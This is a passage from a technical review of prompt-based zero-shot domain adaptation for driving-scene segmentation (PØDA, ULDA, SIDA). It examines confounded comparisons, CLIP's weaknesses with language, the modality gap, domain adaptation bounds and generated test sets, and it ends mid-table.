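An experiment with the time of day provides the best evidence that the model responds to the described condition. Fahes and colleagues used an image-translation model to repaint Cityscapes scenes with the sun anywhere from 30 degrees above the horizon to 40 degrees below it. They adapted the model with prompts naming different times and tested it at each position of the sun. Prompts such as "driving at noon" worked better while the sun was high, and prompts such as "driving at midnight" did better after sunset.

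The best prompt changes with the light, which general variety can't easily explain. The streets, camera and labels also stayed the same throughout, unlike in a comparison between Cityscapes and ACDC. However, a model generated the test images, so they show night as that model renders it. Adapting to a single image from the right time of day beat every prompt at every position of the sun.

The benefit at night also depends on the source domain. When Yang and colleagues trained on GTA5, PØDA scored 13.35 on ACDC's night images and the source-only model scored 12.22, a gain of 1.1 points compared with 6.7 when the source is Cityscapes. Kim and colleagues added SIDA's random mixing to PØDA's styles, which raised the night score from 13.53 to 18.38. In this setting, varying the styles added about four times as much as the prompt had.

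### What the backbone contributes

All of these models start from CLIP's image encoder. Fahes and colleagues trained the source-only model twice on Cityscapes, once with the encoder frozen and once with all its layers trainable. Freezing the encoder has a larger effect than the prompt in snow, in rain and on GTA5, but the prompt adds more at night.

| Encoder | Cityscapes | Night | Snow | Rain | GTA5 |
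|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 69.17 | 14.40 | 22.27 | 26.33 | 32.91 |
| Frozen | 66.82 | 18.31 | 39.28 | 38.20 | 39.59 |

Freezing the encoder instead of fine-tuning it lowers the score on Cityscapes by 2.4 points but raises it in snow by 17, nearly four times the further gain from the sentence "driving in snow". A likely reason is that fine-tuning fits the encoder to fair-weather streets, while freezing preserves what it learned from much more varied pictures. Fahes and colleagues warn that this result applies to their set-up and is "not a universal finding", and that other training settings might improve the fine-tuned models.

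The benefit from the prompt changes with the encoder and with how much of it is frozen:

| Encoder | Snow, source-only | Snow, PØDA | Rain, source-only | Rain, PØDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, only the first group of layers frozen | 30.99 | 37.80 | 30.89 | 40.71 |
| ResNet-50, frozen | 39.28 | 43.90 | 38.20 | 42.31 |
| ResNet-101, frozen | 44.53 | 46.71 | 42.53 | 46.36 |

The partly frozen encoder has the largest gains, at 6.8 points in snow and 9.8 in rain, but the lowest final scores. In snow, it is still worse after adaptation than the fully frozen encoder is without it. A paper could therefore report a large gain simply because it started from a fragile model.

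ResNet-101 is a deeper version of ResNet-50. Without adaptation, it slightly beats the adapted ResNet-50 in both conditions. A developer could get about the same improvement from a bigger encoder as from a prompt, though the model would be slower. PØDA still added 2.2 points in snow and 3.8 in rain to the ResNet-101 model, so the two can be combined. With a different classifier, Semantic FPN, the gain at night was 3.4 points instead of 6.7.

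Domain generalization researchers have moved to much larger foundation models, which need no description of the target. Fahes and colleagues accept that large models suffer less from domain shift, but defend work on small ones because they take little compute to adapt and run fast enough on limited hardware. This is a reasonable case for the research, but it doesn't show how much a sentence adds to a model that is already robust. Comparing ResNet-50 with ResNet-101 gives only a hint. With the larger model, the prompt's gain halved in snow, barely changed in rain and grew on GTA5.

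Scores from different backbones can't show how much of the gain comes from the sentence. DIDEX scored 46.9 on ACDC after training on GTA5 and on generated images whose prompt didn't mention the weather. ULDA also started from GTA5, used a prompt for each ACDC condition and averaged 31.1. The two methods differ in how they use generated images and train the model, so ULDA's lower score doesn't show that weather prompts are harmful. Measuring the effect of a weather prompt would require adding it to DIDEX or removing it from ULDA and changing nothing else. Niemeijer and colleagues did this for DIDEX and found no gain from naming the weather.

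### Comparisons with methods that use target images

The same problem affects the prominent claim that PØDA beats SM-PPM, which uses one unlabelled target image. SM-PPM mixes that image's channel statistics with those of source images. Fahes and colleagues ran SM-PPM with five target images and five training runs for each.

| Test images | SM-PPM, before | SM-PPM, after | PØDA, before | PØDA, after |
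|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 13.07 | 14.60 | 18.31 | 25.03 |
| Snow | 32.60 | 35.61 | 39.28 | 43.90 |
| Rain | 29.78 | 32.23 | 38.20 | 42.31 |

PØDA scores ten points higher than SM-PPM in rain, but its model was already 8.4 points ahead before adaptation. In all three conditions, PØDA's unadapted model scores higher than SM-PPM's adapted one. SM-PPM used a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet with an older segmentation design, while PØDA used CLIP's ResNet-50 with a newer one. Fahes and colleagues therefore compare the gains instead of the final scores.

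Comparing gains is better but still unreliable, as the partly frozen encoder shows. A model with a low starting score may have easy errors left to correct, or its features may be too poor for any adaptation to help much. Comparing a prompt with one photograph on the same backbone is more informative, and the two did about equally well there.

Baselines can also differ between papers that use the same code. For SM-PPM from GTA5 to Cityscapes, Fahes and colleagues report a rise from 30.48 to 39.32, while Yang and colleagues report a rise from 36.60 to 42.80. Yang and colleagues compare this 6.2-point gain with a 6.5-point gain for ULDA, from 36.38 to 42.91. But in their main results, ULDA scores 41.73 in this direction and 42.91 in the opposite one, from Cityscapes to GTA5. With 41.73, ULDA's gain is 5.4 points, which is smaller than SM-PPM's.

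Another comparison comes from object detection on Cityscapes scenes with artificial fog. Fahes and colleagues list two methods that use target images, with mAP scores of 32.0 and 43.3. PØDA scored 47.3. NP+, a method based on random changes to channel statistics, scored 46.3 with neither a prompt nor a target image. PØDA's result therefore doesn't show that language works better than real photographs, since NP+ also outscored both methods that use target images and came within a point of PØDA. The detectors differ here too, so even the order of PØDA and NP+ is uncertain.

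### Choosing settings on the test conditions

Researchers can keep the target images out of training and still use scores on those images to choose settings. The method then benefits from data that a developer with no images of the target condition wouldn't have.

Kim and colleagues chose SIDA's number of generated pictures in this way, and they report two more such comparisons. SIDA beat ULDA only with noise levels between 0.075 and 0.1, and they used 0.075. They also compared four ways of generating the pictures:

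| How the pictures were made | Mean mIoU on ACDC |
|---|---|
| From the fixed prompt "Driving at [domain]" | 42.45 |
| From a longer prompt written without seeing an image | 42.12 |
| By editing a real source image | 41.95 |
| SIDA's final procedure | 43.13 |

ULDA scored 42.47, so the other three procedures score the same or lower. SIDA's average lead of 0.66 points therefore depends on getting all three choices right.

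Choosing the best of several results also exaggerates the gain. If five settings are equally good and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the highest of the five will on average be nearly half a point too high. Several of the reported differences between recent methods are about this size. Testing the chosen setting on a new set of images would remove the bias, because luck on the old images doesn't carry over.

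As precautions, Fahes and colleagues picked simple prompts without tuning them and always tested the last version of the model from training rather than the best one. But they compared different layers and numbers of mining steps on the same ACDC images they used for the main results, so readers can't tell how well a developer would have chosen these settings without those images.

Copying errors can also distort a gain. In the main results of Kim and colleagues, the source-only score for fog is 38.20, the same as for rain, but Yang and colleagues give 49.98 for the same model in fog. SIDA's gain in fog is 3.9 points with the correct baseline and 15.6 with the one in the table.

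### The fire and sandstorm images

One test set does cover conditions that researchers lack images of. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe driving scenarios that would be hard for an automated car. They chose sandstorm and fire from its answers, considering both the scarcity of data and CLIP's ability to understand scenes. They gathered "several images" of these conditions from public websites and had them annotated. They don't give the number of images or describe how the annotators dealt with parts hidden by dust or smoke.

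Kim and colleagues later tested SIDA on the same set. These are the published scores for models trained on Cityscapes:

| | Sandstorm | Fire |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 19.58 | 10.08 |
| CLIPstyler | 23.16 | 12.36 |
| PØDA | 24.39 | 15.43 |
| ULDA | 25.72 | 19.52 |
| SIDA | 28.02 | 22.14 |

Every method improves on the source-only model, and SIDA more than doubles its score in fire. SIDA also leads ULDA by more than two points in both conditions, a much larger margin than on ACDC. Kim and colleagues chose the number of pictures and the noise level using ACDC, so this is a fairer test of those choices than ACDC. Still, SIDA's score in fire is only about a third of the source-only model's score on Cityscapes.

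The small size of the set makes the scores hard to interpret. With 19 classes, each class contributes up to 100/19, or 5.3 points, to the mIoU. If only one image contains a bus, a model that labels that bus perfectly scores 5.3 points more than one that misses it. PØDA's whole gain is 4.8 points in sandstorms and 5.4 in fire. One object probably didn't cause all of either gain, but the papers report no measure of uncertainty that would rule out that possibility.

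The choice of conditions may also favour methods based on CLIP, because Yang and colleagues took account of what CLIP can represent. The pictures, like CLIP's training data, come from public websites, so CLIP may have been trained on similar pictures or even the same ones. A rare condition that CLIP represents poorly would be a harder test.

These results don't include a model trained with noise, so readers can't separate the effect of the sentence from the effect of varied features in the conditions that best justify zero-shot adaptation. In the other tests, training with noise produced anywhere from two-fifths of PØDA's gain to more than the full gain. That range is too wide to estimate how much noise training would help in a sandstorm.

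Yang and colleagues also report an average gain of 8.11 points over all six conditions, which is too high. The six source-only scores average 29.24, not the printed 27.57, so the average gain is 6.4 points.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study that wants to show adaptation to a described condition could add the following to the usual comparison with a source-only model:

1. Random changes of the same size. The researchers would measure how far the prompt moves each channel's mean and standard deviation, then move them equally far in random directions. The model should get the same number of training rounds as the prompted one.
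2. The same prompt without the condition. For "driving in snow" this is "driving", and for ULDA it means removing the weather from the class descriptions too.
3. Swapped prompts. A model adapted to snow should be tested at night, in rain and in fog, and the others likewise. If the models adapt to what the prompts describe, the snow model should be the best one in snow and the night model the best at night. If one model wins everywhere, it has probably just become more robust.
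4. One backbone for all methods, including at least one recent foundation model, with scores before and after adaptation.
5. Settings fixed before the final test. Researchers could tune on rain and fog, for example, and then run the method once on sandstorms.
6. A documented test set, with the number of images, the labelling rules and the number of pixels in each class. Repeating the calculation on random selections of the images would show how much the score depends on a few of them.

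Most of this takes little time. PØDA needs about half an hour per prompt on one graphics card, so five runs for each of four conditions take around ten hours. Swapping the prompts requires no further training, only testing each adapted model on all four conditions. The slow part is labelling images of rare conditions. At the 3.3 hours per image that ACDC required, 100 images of sandstorms would take 330 hours.

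## What a description leaves out of the real condition

The description "driving in a sandstorm" doesn't specify how thick the dust is, how low the sun is or whether the lens is scratched. Adapting a model to this description therefore leaves open which sandstorms the model can handle. A score on 100 labelled images of sandstorms would apply to sandstorms like those in the images, but a car might encounter different ones.

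### One sentence, many kinds of fog

A target domain is one probability distribution over images and labels. A sentence z fits a whole set of such distributions, 𝒫(z). In zero-shot adaptation it helps to keep three distributions apart:

- Q is the distribution of the altered features or generated pictures that the developer trains on.
- P_B is the distribution that a benchmark's images come from.
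- P_D is the distribution that the car meets in use.

A published score estimates the error under the benchmark distribution P_B, but a safety claim concerns the error under the deployment distribution P_D. Both may belong to 𝒫(z), the set of distributions that fit the description z, and still differ a lot. The distribution of altered features, Q, may not belong to 𝒫(z), because those features may not match any real weather.

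Fog shows how large the differences can be. It reduces an object's contrast exponentially with distance. Meteorologists define visibility V as roughly the distance at which 5% of a beam of light remains, so an object at distance d keeps about 0.05^(d/V) of its contrast.

| Distance of the object | Contrast left, visibility 200 m | Contrast left, visibility 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 86% | 22% |
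| 20 m | 74% | 5% |
| 40 m | 55% | 0.25% |

The phrase "driving in fog" covers both thin fog, in which a black coat is easy to see against a white wall 40 metres away, and fog so thick that the coat and wall differ by less than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Other details multiply the possibilities. At night, headlights light up the fog. Drops on the lens blur parts of the picture and smear lights. Pedestrians are rarer on a motorway than in a town centre. Two levels of visibility, day or night, a dry or wet lens, and motorway or town traffic already make 16 combinations. ACDC contains no fog at night, so it has no images for half of them.

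A description also leaves out how often each combination occurs. Suppose a model misses 5% of pedestrians in fog with 200 metres of visibility and 60% in fog with 20 metres. If 90% of the pedestrians in a test set appear in the thinner fog and the rest in the thicker fog, the measured miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. On a route where half the pedestrians appear in the thicker fog, the same model misses 32.5%, even though the prompt is the same.

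SIDA mixes styles randomly to address such variation in strength. A short prompt also doesn't specify what the scene contains. When Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate scenes directly from "Driving at [domain]", the images tended to focus on only one or two objects, unlike the busy streets in Cityscapes.

A developer can write a longer prompt, such as "driving at night in fog with a visibility of 20 metres and a wet lens". The longer prompt describes fewer image distributions, but it helps only if the extra words change CLIP's embedding in the right way.

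### What CLIP misses in a sentence

The best-documented weakness of CLIP and similar models is negation. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built a benchmark of 79,000 examples from images, video and medical data. The models had to retrieve images from descriptions that exclude something, or choose between captions with negations, and they often did no better than chance. This is probably in part because people rarely caption a photograph with what it doesn't show. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7% of the captions in pretraining data contain a negation. But CLIP doesn't ignore negation entirely. Quantmeyer (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, located parts of its text encoder that process it.

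ODDs often contain exclusions, such as "no ice" or "no unlit roads", which a prompt may fail to convey. A developer who adds "without street lights" to a prompt may push the features towards pictures of street lights, because the prompt still names them.

Word order is another weakness. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) reports that these models are severely insensitive to it on ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. A model that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words can't distinguish "a wet lens and a dry road" from "a dry lens and a wet road".

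*The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that language models do well on ARO without seeing the images, because many of the false captions are scrambled sentences. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model relates words to pictures correctly. Low scores are still a concern, since a model could have passed much of the test by reading the captions alone.

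CLIP handles some attributes better than others. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) maps which parts of an image CLIP relies on when it matches the image to particular words. With colour words, the maps picked out the right object fairly well, but adding words for location made no difference. A prompt that places the glare on the left may therefore work no better than one that only mentions glare.

The most important detail in a description of fog is how thick it is. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) compared the embeddings of 25 quantity words, from zero to 100, with those of "fewer" and "more". "Zero" was the closest to both. These words describe numbers of objects, not the strength of weather, so a more direct test would compare the embeddings of "visibility of 20 metres" and "visibility of 200 metres" with those of photographs taken at those visibilities. Still, the result gives little reason to expect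 CLIP to distinguish the two visibilities.

*Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) also found that CLIP relies mainly on an object's overall label and makes little use of finer descriptors, such as "fluffy tails". If the same is true of weather, the word "fog" will dominate the embedding whatever else the developer adds to the prompt. That would fit PØDA's results, in which longer prompts did not consistently help.

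### The distance between text and images

Even when CLIP represents a sentence well, the sentence's embedding lies far from those of the pictures it describes. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and found that images and texts occupy completely separate regions, a separation they call the modality gap. All the embeddings have length 1, and the centre of the images was 0.82 from the centre of the texts. For comparison, two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart.

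PØDA moves the embedding of a daytime street image towards the embedding of the prompt, but the embeddings of real night photographs are elsewhere. In a simplified example with three coordinates, the first stands for day, the second for night, and the third separates images from texts.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Text | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |

Moving the day image all the way to the night text gives (0, 1, −1), where there are no photographs. Adding the difference between the two texts, (−1, 1, 0), to the day image gives (0, 1, 1), which is the night image. LADS uses such differences, while PØDA moves towards the text itself and stops after 100 steps. Moving past the region of real images might be one reason more steps lowered the night score, though this is a conjecture.

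Using differences works only if texts and images are arranged in the same way. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) checked this for object classes in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. They ranked each class's neighbours by closeness, once for images and once for texts, and measured how much the two rankings differed. The measure is 0 for identical rankings and averages 0.5 for unrelated ones. For CLIP it was 0.34 on a dataset with ten classes and about 0.5 on four datasets with 100 classes, so the two arrangements differ a lot, at least for objects. These rankings don't measure the direction from day to night, which could still be similar for texts and images.

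Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues argue that each encoder's embeddings start in a separate narrow cone, and that contrastive training keeps the cones apart. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) attribute the gap to the contrastive loss itself in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on altered views of the same handwritten digits. With a low temperature (the setting that controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity), the two sets of embeddings overlapped at first but immediately separated.

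Schrodi and colleagues instead blame captions, which leave out most of what a picture contains. An image encoder can't predict which details a caption will mention, so it learns to represent mainly those that captions usually mention, which are mostly objects. This explanation matters most for adaptation. If few captions describe visibility in fog, CLIP's image embeddings may barely represent it, and moving text and image embeddings closer together wouldn't add the missing information.

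Simple corrections after training don't seem to help. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), two studies found that narrowing the modality gap this way can lower performance. Changing the training may work better. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with a loss that also compares images with other images and texts with other texts. This narrowed the gap and improved zero-shot classification on all their benchmarks, though these test object classes rather than weather.

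### Changes that channel statistics can't make

Even with a perfect embedding of the prompt, PIN couldn't turn the features of a clear street into those of a foggy one, because it changes each channel in the same way at every position. Fahes and colleagues acknowledge that PIN assumes domains differ only in visual style, not in the camera or scene content, and that the mean and standard deviation of each channel fully describe that style.

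In fog, the brightness of an object at distance d is roughly

t · J + (1 − t) · A, with t = 0.05^(d/V)

where J is the object's brightness in clear air and A is the brightness of the fog. This is also a scaling and a shift, but the amounts depend on distance. At a visibility of 200 metres, t is 0.86 for a car 10 metres away and 0.55 for one 40 metres away. PIN would have to use the same factor for both cars. The comparison is only approximate, because PIN changes features and not brightness.

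Rescaling a whole channel at once has three further consequences:

- Equal values stay equal. If the channel responds equally to a near pedestrian and a distant one, it still does so after PIN, although fog would weaken the distant one more.
- As long as the new standard deviation is positive, the order of the values stays the same. A headlight reflected in a wet road can turn one of the darkest patches of the picture into the brightest, and PIN can't reproduce that.
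- Nothing disappears. Unless the new standard deviation is zero, anyone who knows the old and new statistics can undo the change. A pedestrian who was detectable in the clear features therefore remains so in the altered ones.

As a result, a classifier that a developer adapts with PIN never trains on a scene in which the weather hides something.

SIDA relaxes the restriction by restyling parts of the scene separately, but it mixes the styles at random, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Kim and colleagues plotted the style statistics of adapted features next to those of real ACDC images, and SIDA's lay closer to the real ones than PØDA's or ULDA's. This suggests a better match in overall style, but it doesn't show whether glare and hidden objects are in realistic places. The plot also required real images of each condition.

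Image generators don't have this limitation. They can draw a reflection in one place and hide a pedestrian in another, but they risk label drift.

### Labels for objects that fog hides

PØDA reuses the Cityscapes labels. When thick fog completely hides a pedestrian 40 metres away, the label "person" is still true of the street, but a perception model can't detect a pedestrian who isn't visible in the image. Whether the label is right depends on its purpose, because a car's planning software still has to account for the pedestrian.

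Suppose fog turns many distant patches the same grey, and the original labels mark 70% of them as building, 25% as car and 5% as person. If the patches and their surroundings look identical, the best a model can do in training is learn these frequencies. It will then label every such patch as building. "Unknown" would be a safer answer, but it isn't among the 19 classes that Cityscapes uses for evaluation.

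PIN avoids this conflict because its version of fog hides nothing. The labels stay learnable, but the training examples are easier than real fog. In a generated image, fog may completely hide a pedestrian, and keeping the original label then trains the model to predict pedestrians without visual evidence.

Test labels can also leave out part of the real condition. ACDC's scores exclude the pixels that its annotators couldn't make out, which is fair for comparing methods but removes some of the places where the weather hides the most. The annotators' clear reference photographs come from a different drive, so annotators can use them to confirm where a hidden kerb is, but not whether a hidden pedestrian is there.

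### Why source data can't bound the error

The best-known theoretical result on domain adaptation shows which facts about the target domain a developer would need. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published it in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). It applies to yes-or-no classifiers, such as one that decides whether a pixel shows a person. For any model h in a class H of possible models,

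R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(P_S, P_T) + λ

The terms are:

- R_T(h) and R_S(h) are the model's error rates in the target domain and the source domain.
- d(P_S, P_T) is the divergence between the two domains. To find it, take two models in H and compare how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs of models.
- λ is the joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H can achieve. It is large if no model in H works well in both domains, for example because similar images need different labels.

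To prove the bound, let h\* be the model that achieves the joint error. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree in the target domain. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½ d higher than their rate of disagreement in the source domain. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h\*). Adding these up gives the bound.

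For example, suppose a model has a source error of 5%, and two models in H disagree on 2% of clear-weather pixels and 30% of foggy ones. Then ½ d is at least 28 percentage points. If the joint error is 4%, the bound is at least 37%. The actual error may be far lower, because the bound has to cover the worst case.

| Term | What the developer needs to estimate it |
|---|---|
| Source error | Labelled source images |
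| Divergence | Images from both domains, without labels |
| Joint error | Labelled images from both domains |

A developer with no target images can estimate only the source error. One might try to measure the divergence with simulated fog, Q, in place of real fog. But the divergence obeys

d(P_S, P_T) ≤ d(P_S, Q) + d(Q, P_T)

and the last term, the difference between simulated and real fog, is again unknown.

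*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál, 2010) examines three assumptions that might guarantee success for a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data: the two domains' images are similar (a small divergence), some model in the hypothesis class H does well in both domains (a small joint error), and a given image has the same correct label in both domains (covariate shift). It proves that covariate shift with only one of the other two assumptions doesn't guarantee success.

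A simple case shows why the images need to be similar. In thick fog, pedestrians and bollards may appear as the same narrow grey shape. Suppose these shapes are always pedestrians in one town and always bollards in another. No clear photograph contains such a shape, so the source data are compatible with both towns. For each town, some model works well both there and in clear weather. But the developer has to choose one model, and a model that labels 90% of the shapes correctly in one town gets 90% of them wrong in the other. Unlabelled pictures from the towns wouldn't help, because the shapes look the same in both.

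The theorems show that a guarantee needs further assumptions about the target domain. They concern the worst case, so adaptation to real fog may still work. A developer who relies on a prompt assumes that fog as CLIP represents it resembles the fog the car will meet. This may be reasonable, but the developer can't confirm it from clear-weather images.

### What an imperfect description can still do

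A rough description can still improve a model. If the developer trains on Q, the same bound applies with Q as the source domain, so it depends on how close Q is to the real condition. Simulated fog can therefore help without being realistic, as long as it is closer to real fog than clear weather is and keeps labels that the model can learn from. PØDA's clear gain over noise training at night suggests that a prompt can achieve this.

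Words work best when the change is simple and CLIP represents it well. Fahes and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which even digits were red and odd digits were blue, so it learned to rely on colour. Adapting the features with PØDA, using the prompts "Blue digit" for even digits and "Red digit" for odd ones, raised accuracy on randomly coloured test digits from 55.83% to 64.16%. A colour change affects the whole digit evenly and hides none of it, so it avoids the main weaknesses of channel statistics.

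CLIP can also relate larger changes of style to words. In *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*, Zeng, Su and colleagues (2025) took the average embedding of sketches or sculptures of an object, subtracted the average embedding of photographs of it, and used a captioning program to describe the difference. The descriptions were mainly style words such as "sketch" and "sculpture", along with background words such as "white".

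They then asked a language model to list many kinds of image and trained classifiers to be less sensitive to the differences between them. This raised one classifier's accuracy on sculptures from 70.44% to 75.76%, even though its only training images were photographs. A varied list of descriptions can therefore help even when none is precise. But CLIP scored 82.05% on the same sculptures without further training, so the descriptions recovered only part of the accuracy lost by training on photographs.

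If a condition is hard to describe, one photograph can replace the sentence. The photograph's embedding comes from the image encoder, so neither CLIP's errors in processing language nor the modality gap affects it. A photograph should clearly outperform a prompt if these were the main obstacles, but it did not on ACDC and GTA5. Fahes and colleagues suggest that a random photograph may not represent the whole target domain as well as a prompt does.

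The time-of-day experiment supports this explanation, because each test had only one position of the sun and one photograph worked better than every prompt. A photograph therefore seems more useful than a sentence for adapting to a narrow condition, but less useful for a broad one. However, a developer who can take one photograph in thick fog can probably take more, and could use some of them for testing.

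### Conditions from experts and from recorded data

Safety engineers face a similar problem when they write an ODD. Experts usually write it early in development, as a list of parameters with permitted ranges and the relations between them (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026, *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*). In one example, the paper translates driving or flying "at night in rainy weather" into a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with precipitation and cloud cover above zero. These precise ranges still cover both drizzle and a cloudburst, and in northern Europe they also cover sunny intervals on a showery June evening.

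Christensen and colleagues propose to derive the ODD from recorded data instead. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured parameters, such as speed or altitude. The method surrounds each recorded point xᵢ with an affinity αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. It combines the affinities as

α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two recorded points give a new condition affinities of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition belongs to the ODD if this value reaches a threshold. Developers use separate records to set the threshold so that only a chosen share of valid conditions falls outside the ODD.

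The team tested the method on two parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, for which they already knew the correct operational design domain (ODD). More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were valid. But with the threshold set to exclude about 10% of valid records, it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for vertical avoidance and 46% for horizontal avoidance. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted range.

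Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that such an ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes any unsafe conditions that were recorded, unless someone excludes them, and omits safe conditions that nobody recorded. For a camera system, the choice of parameters would also matter. If the car doesn't record whether its lens is wet, a foggy drive with a wet lens looks the same in the data as one with a dry lens.

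An expert can add "sandstorm" to an ODD without any images of one, and prompt-based adaptation then offers a way to prepare the model for it. An ODD built from the developer's recordings would exclude sandstorms until someone had recorded one on a drive.

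## Predicting performance in a condition without images of it

A developer who adapts a model to sandstorms also has to find out how well it works in them. Even if the adapted model is much better than the old one, the developer may not know whether it misses 5% of pedestrians or 40%. For night and snow, the developer can measure this on ACDC's labelled images. Without such images, the developer can test on generated pictures, run the system in a simulator, or extrapolate from conditions that have test data.

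### Testing on generated images

In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) generated test sets for conditions that also have real ones, so that they could compare results on the two. They kept the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fixed and trained a ControlNet on top of it, so that a map of pixel labels determines the layout of each image. They trained the ControlNet only on the Cityscapes training set, with captions from a CLIP-based program. The generator's ability to draw snow or darkness therefore comes from Stable Diffusion's pre-training.

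Each test picture was generated from a label map from the Cityscapes validation set, a caption, and the name of the condition, such as "in snow". The label map also serves as the correct answer for scoring. Generating a picture takes about four seconds on a single graphics card, and roughly 500 pictures gave stable results, so a test set for a new condition takes about half an hour.

They scored 40 published models, all trained only on Cityscapes, on the generated pictures and on real ones. The real pictures came from ACDC and, to test a change of country, from the Indian Driving Dataset. They compared the two sets of mIoU scores using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the points for the 40 models lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relation.

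| Source of the test pictures | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| TSIT, trained on real pictures of the condition | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Physics-based fog simulator | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

A developer could instead rank models by their ordinary Cityscapes scores. At night, scores on the generated images correlated with actual performance more than twice as strongly as Cityscapes scores did. In fog, Cityscapes scores had a correlation of 0.78, as high as that of scores on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Generated tests therefore helped most where conditions differed most from Cityscapes.

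These correlations are imprecise. If the 40 models were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 would run from about 0.73 to 0.92. Many of the models are variants of the same design, so the real uncertainty is greater, and small differences between generators are weak evidence that one is better than another.

The correlations for single classes are mostly lower. For people, they range from 0.52 in rain to 0.86 on the Indian images, and for riders, from 0.16 on the Indian images to 0.55 at night. The correlation for walls in fog is 0.03. So a generated test that ranks models well by mIoU can rank them poorly on the objects a safety claim is about.

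Synthetic images that look more like the real ones don't necessarily predict performance better. Loiseau and colleagues measured how far each set of synthetic images was from the real ones with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is closer. In fog, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an FID of 163.3 and the physics-based simulator 182.8, but the simulator's images predicted the real scores slightly better. *Are NeRFs Ready for Autonomous Driving* (Lindstrom, 2024), however, found FID to be a strong indicator of how differently perception models behave on real images and on computer reconstructions of them. Computing FID requires real images of the condition.

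Loiseau and colleagues also used the generated pictures to correct the models' confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. They used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A larger T makes the model less confident. Choosing T on generated pictures improved calibration on real pictures for at least 90% of the models in each ACDC condition and for 72.5% of the models on the Indian images.

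However, the pictures didn't have to show the right condition. Loiseau and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts for 28 places, seasons and kinds of weather suggested by ChatGPT, and every model improved in all four ACDC conditions. Every model still improved in rain after they removed the rain prompt, although prompts such as "hurricane" remained. As with PØDA, some of the benefit seems to come from variety.

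In a related test, the team painted objects outside the Cityscapes classes, such as elephants and armchairs, into Cityscapes scenes and measured how well each model's confidence scores singled them out. On 656 pictures the team selected by hand, the results correlated at around 0.8 with those on real photographs of unusual objects. The correlation was somewhat weaker on all 23,040 pictures.

The team also generated images of flooded streets and burning buildings, and the stronger models did visibly better on them than the weaker ones, but the team had no scores on real images of these conditions to compare with. The evidence that generated tests work comes from night, rain, snow, fog and scenes from India, which are all common in photographs on the web.

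### The right ranking with the wrong error rate

Even a perfect correlation says nothing about the level of the errors. Suppose a developer tests three models on generated sandstorms, and someone later measures them in real ones:

| Model | Pedestrians missed, generated | Pedestrians missed, real |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% |
| B | 4% | 20% |
| C | 6% | 30% |

The correlation is exactly 1, and A is the best model on both the generated test and real images. If the safety requirement is to miss at most 5%, A and B pass the generated test, but all three models fail on real images. The correlation can't show that the real error is five times as high, because it stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a positive number or increased by a constant. Finding that factor requires testing models on labelled real images.

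The difference can also be in the opposite direction and can vary between models. *What's in Common?* (2025) introduces a benchmark for a different task, reasoning across several scenes.

The synthetic images were generally harder than the real ones, but the gap was smaller for the weaker models, so a developer who applied one fixed correction to every score would get some of them wrong.

Loiseau and colleagues recommend generated tests mainly for filtering out weak prototypes before real-world validation, and their results support this use. They also imagine that generated tests might one day replace real validation entirely, which would require the two to agree on error rates as well as rankings.

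### Later checks of synthetic weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a similar comparison with simpler image effects. They applied 15 standard corruptions, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, to Cityscapes images and compared the scores of many segmentation models with their scores on ACDC. The average over all corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with the real scores. Single conditions varied widely:

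| Synthetic effect | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
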